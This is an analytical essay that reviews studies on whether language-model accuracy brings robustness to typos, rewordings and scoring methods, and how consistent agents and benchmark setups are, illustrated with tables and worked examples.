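A leaderboard would need no separate column for robustness if the most accurate models were always the most robust. Some researchers think this is nearly true because typos and odd wording mostly cause trouble on tasks a model hasn't mastered. They argue that developers can therefore concentrate on accuracy and expect robustness to follow. Others reply that better models still have weaknesses, though often new ones. HELM's results partly support both views. Accuracy and robustness rose together across its 30 models, yet TNLG, one of the most accurate, lost almost half its score on NarrativeQA when the text changed.

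### Consistency on easy and hard tasks

Most robustness studies use tasks that models still do poorly on, which could make the models look more fragile than they are in routine work. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses six datasets that vary widely in difficulty. The nine open-weight models it tests averaged 97% on IMDB film reviews, 92% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, 76% on MMLU and 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average scores on the other two datasets fell between those for MMLU and GPQA.

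Each model answered 100 questions per dataset under 24 conditions, which combined two wordings of the instructions, either two or four solved examples, three noise options and two settings for the randomness of the output. The noise options were no noise, another character such as a tab in place of each space, or a random string at the start and end. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times, right or wrong.

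Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. By comparison, a model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would get all 24 versions right only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are already reliable on tasks like this one, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

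Similarly, Miller and colleagues found that models that did better on SQuAD also did better on text from new sources. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, finds that prompts with higher average scores also have scores that vary less when the prompt's style changes, although scores near 100% have little room to vary.

An experiment by Racharak and colleagues is better evidence about cause, because it made the same questions easier for the same models by adding background information. Without this information, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 78% to 84% of the questions correctly and passed 72% to 86% of the typo tests. With it, accuracy rose to between 92% and 96%, and the pass rate on typo tests rose to between 92% and 98%. The experiment used only 50 questions, but we would expect this improvement if robustness depends on how well a model can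 do the task. Pass rates on negation tests stayed lower, though faulty expected answers may explain some of those failures.

### Equally accurate models can differ

The 92.4% figure is less helpful for choosing a model. Accuracy varied mainly between datasets, so the correlation mostly shows that models are more consistent on easy tasks. A shop that needs a complaint assistant already has its task, so it wants to know whether two equally accurate models are equally robust. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point difference in accuracy came with a 40-point difference in consistency.

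A model can also be consistent because it always fails. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support their case with results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where a model is robust if its score on each question changes little between versions. On FinQA, one of ToRR's datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%. The correlation between accuracy and robustness in the published figures is about −0.1 for all 14 models and about 0.6 without Llama 3.1 8B.

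The correlation also doesn't establish that mastering a task makes a model robust. Models would answer clear, easy questions both accurately and consistently even if better training did nothing for robustness on other questions. Some instability also remains on mastered tasks. The models were wrong on the IMDB reviews only 3% to 5% of the time, but between 6% and 19% of the reviews, depending on the model, got more than one answer across the 24 versions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also didn't test closed models, deliberate attacks or the use of software tools, so their results don't fully support their advice to measure robustness less.

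### Which of the older tests still found faults

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, compared four kinds of test on larger models than the tests' designers had used. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, then tested them on 101 pairings of training and test data that other researchers had used from 2020 to 2022.

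Many outside datasets were no longer difficult. In 14 of the pairings, at least one model with over 90% accuracy on the ordinary test lost no more than 3% on the outside data, and often a small model achieved this. Gaps on other tests were still large. The table shows the best result on each from models that scored at least 85% on the ordinary test. The gap is the model's ordinary score minus its score on the harder test, so a negative gap means that it did better on the harder test.

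| Test | Best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, IMDB contrast set | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| NLI, hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| NLI, hypothesis copies an unbroken string of words from the premise | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions, BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | 9.9 |
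| Questions about news articles, NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 |

The second and third rows come from the test that McCoy and colleagues built to expose models' reliance on shared words. The best model had overcome one form of this shortcut, but no model had fully overcome a closely related form. A single average over the whole test would have hidden this difference.

The models in the Adversarial NLI rows were trained only on ordinary NLI data, yet they scored about 5 points higher on the last two rounds than Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa, which was trained on Adversarial NLI itself. That is slow progress for such a large increase in size. The scores are three years old and come from models that are small by current standards, so we can't use them to predict how a leading 2026 model would do.

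CheckList's tests also still found faults. All 19 models scored above 89% on ordinary question pairs, but none reached 95% on even half of the 53 behavioural tests, and on seven tests none got above 60%. At least one of CheckList's released tests had faulty labels, and some of these seven may too. Larger models usually did better, but on several tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one model size to the next larger one.

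For contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues used a different model, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, which had been trained on nearly all the datasets involved. It was much better at answering the original questions than at answering whole sets of near-identical questions with different answers. Asking it to reason step by step didn't raise its consistency on any dataset. They cite earlier work in which one expert wrote a contrast set of 1,000 examples in about a week, which is little work for a test that can still reveal faults after a model performs very well on the original data.

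Automatic attacks added the least. Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same and a simple detector failed to flag the altered text. Under this definition, the success rate of the TextFooler attack on GPT-2 XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. The detector had trained on TextFooler's edits, so this is the most favourable case for the defender. The study also used GPT-4 to check whether the correct answers had changed, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%. Despite these limitations, a tester with limited time would do better to begin with behavioural tests and contrast sets.

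Behavioural tests can also find faults in newer models, as Ng and colleagues' hate speech tests did with counter speech.

### Sensitivity to wording and the scoring method

HELM's results showed that a large language model's score also depends on the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023. But when a program scores answers by a rigid rule, a change in format can look like a change in ability.

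*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to instructions comes from how answers are scored. The study tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. The usual scoring method takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across instructions fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

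Hua and colleagues also report that Gemma-2's accuracy still varied by 0.17 across the 12 versions. That can't be right if the standard deviation is 0.005, because 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. They may have meant 0.017, which would fit their argument.

In their check with human judges, however, individual answers were less stable than the averages. People marked one model's answers to all 12 versions of 50 questions per benchmark. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, and for only 52% on GPQA. The wording of the instructions therefore determined whether the model was right on more than a quarter of the questions. The average can hide this, because accuracy stays the same if a new wording makes ten answers wrong and ten others right. Better scoring largely solves the problem for someone comparing models, but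 a user who asks one question can still get a wrong answer because of how the instructions are worded.

Altering the questions themselves lowers scores more. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. They checked samples with a language model and, for the riskiest changes, with experts; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed. The table shows the largest loss from any alteration of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

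| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra symbols at the start or end | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray symbols hurt GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 far less than the small Llama model, but GPT-5 lost more from paraphrases than any open model in the study. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so it might do better with its normal settings. Word changes hurt every model by a similar amount. Each figure is the loss from the worst of several alterations, so a typical alteration does less damage. The models also had to reply with a letter, so some of the losses may come from answers in the wrong format. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little.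 Its average loss across three damaging word changes fell from 2.79 points to 2.38. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both commercial models.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score:

brittleness = variance between versions of the same question / total variance in correctness

The brittleness score was around half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. But the score can rise as a model improves. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right in every version, 30 wrong in every version, and the other 10 right half the time. Its accuracy is 65% and its brittleness 11%. Model B gets 95 right in every version and the other 5 right half the time. Its accuracy is 97.5% and its brittleness 51%, although its answers are unstable on half as many questions. B is still the more reliable model, but robustness tests are more useful for finding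 its errors because they all depend on wording.

Some recent models do well on paraphrase tests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines what models choose to protect first, for example a watercolour painting or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Rewording 262 such questions caused no statistically reliable change in four models' choices. The researchers had discarded any rewording that either of two judges rejected, and they caution that other rewordings could still have an effect.

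### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task and can go wrong at any of them, so one success is weak evidence that it would succeed again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on every task, using 165 research and file-handling problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline customer service requests in another benchmark, τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

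They measured consistency on each task from *p*, the share of runs that succeeded:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures out of five also give 1, so the score means little without the accuracy.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and how well agents predicted their own success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well when the researchers made software tools fail at random. Surprisingly, many did worse when GPT-4o reworded their instructions, although the latest models had improved modestly.

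Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, which counts against the view that consistency improves with ability. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can attempt a task in more ways. The result doesn't refute Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim about mastered tasks, however, since both benchmarks are much harder than classifying film reviews.

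How much consistency across runs matters depends on who checks the work. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time, but one always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks, while the other has a 90% chance on every task. Over five runs, the first succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks and the second on only 59% (0.9⁵). Staff can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they would have to check everything the second one does. A programmer who reviews each change may find either agent useful, but an airline that lets an agent issue refunds unattended has much more to lose from the second.

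### One model, two setups

An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. ARC Prize tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, the developer's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

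| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard setup, where a little reasoning gave worse results than none, but it had little effect in the adapted setup.

The gap remained in the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup, and ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably also with its developer's own setup. Two November 2026 posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give scores on the standard setup of 70.3% for Astra and 79% for Fable. Which model is ahead seems to depend on the setup.

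This differs from a failure caused by a typo, because the adapted setup lets the model remember more. The standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its developer intended. But a company that connects Astra to its own software and discards the hidden reasoning can't expect the performance behind the 100% result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when the software kept its reasoning and condensed its history. A company should therefore test the whole product, since a model's accuracy on hard tasks in one setup may not carry over to another.

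### Small gaps at high volume

With the right setup and a strong model, the remaining gaps can look too small to test for. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, lost only about 2 points on MMLU from typos. Suppose a service answers 10 million messages a day, a fifth of them contain typos, and its accuracy on those is 2 points lower:

10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 40,000 extra wrong answers a day

Average accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, but if it was 98% on clean text, that means a fifth more mistakes. The extra mistakes all affect people whose messages contain typos, who may include many customers writing in a second language.

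A shop that receives 500 messages a day would see about two extra mistakes daily. A mistake might only delay a refund, but a missed report of an overheating plug could lead to a fire. The shop can easily find out which mistakes to expect by rerunning its old complaints with typos added.
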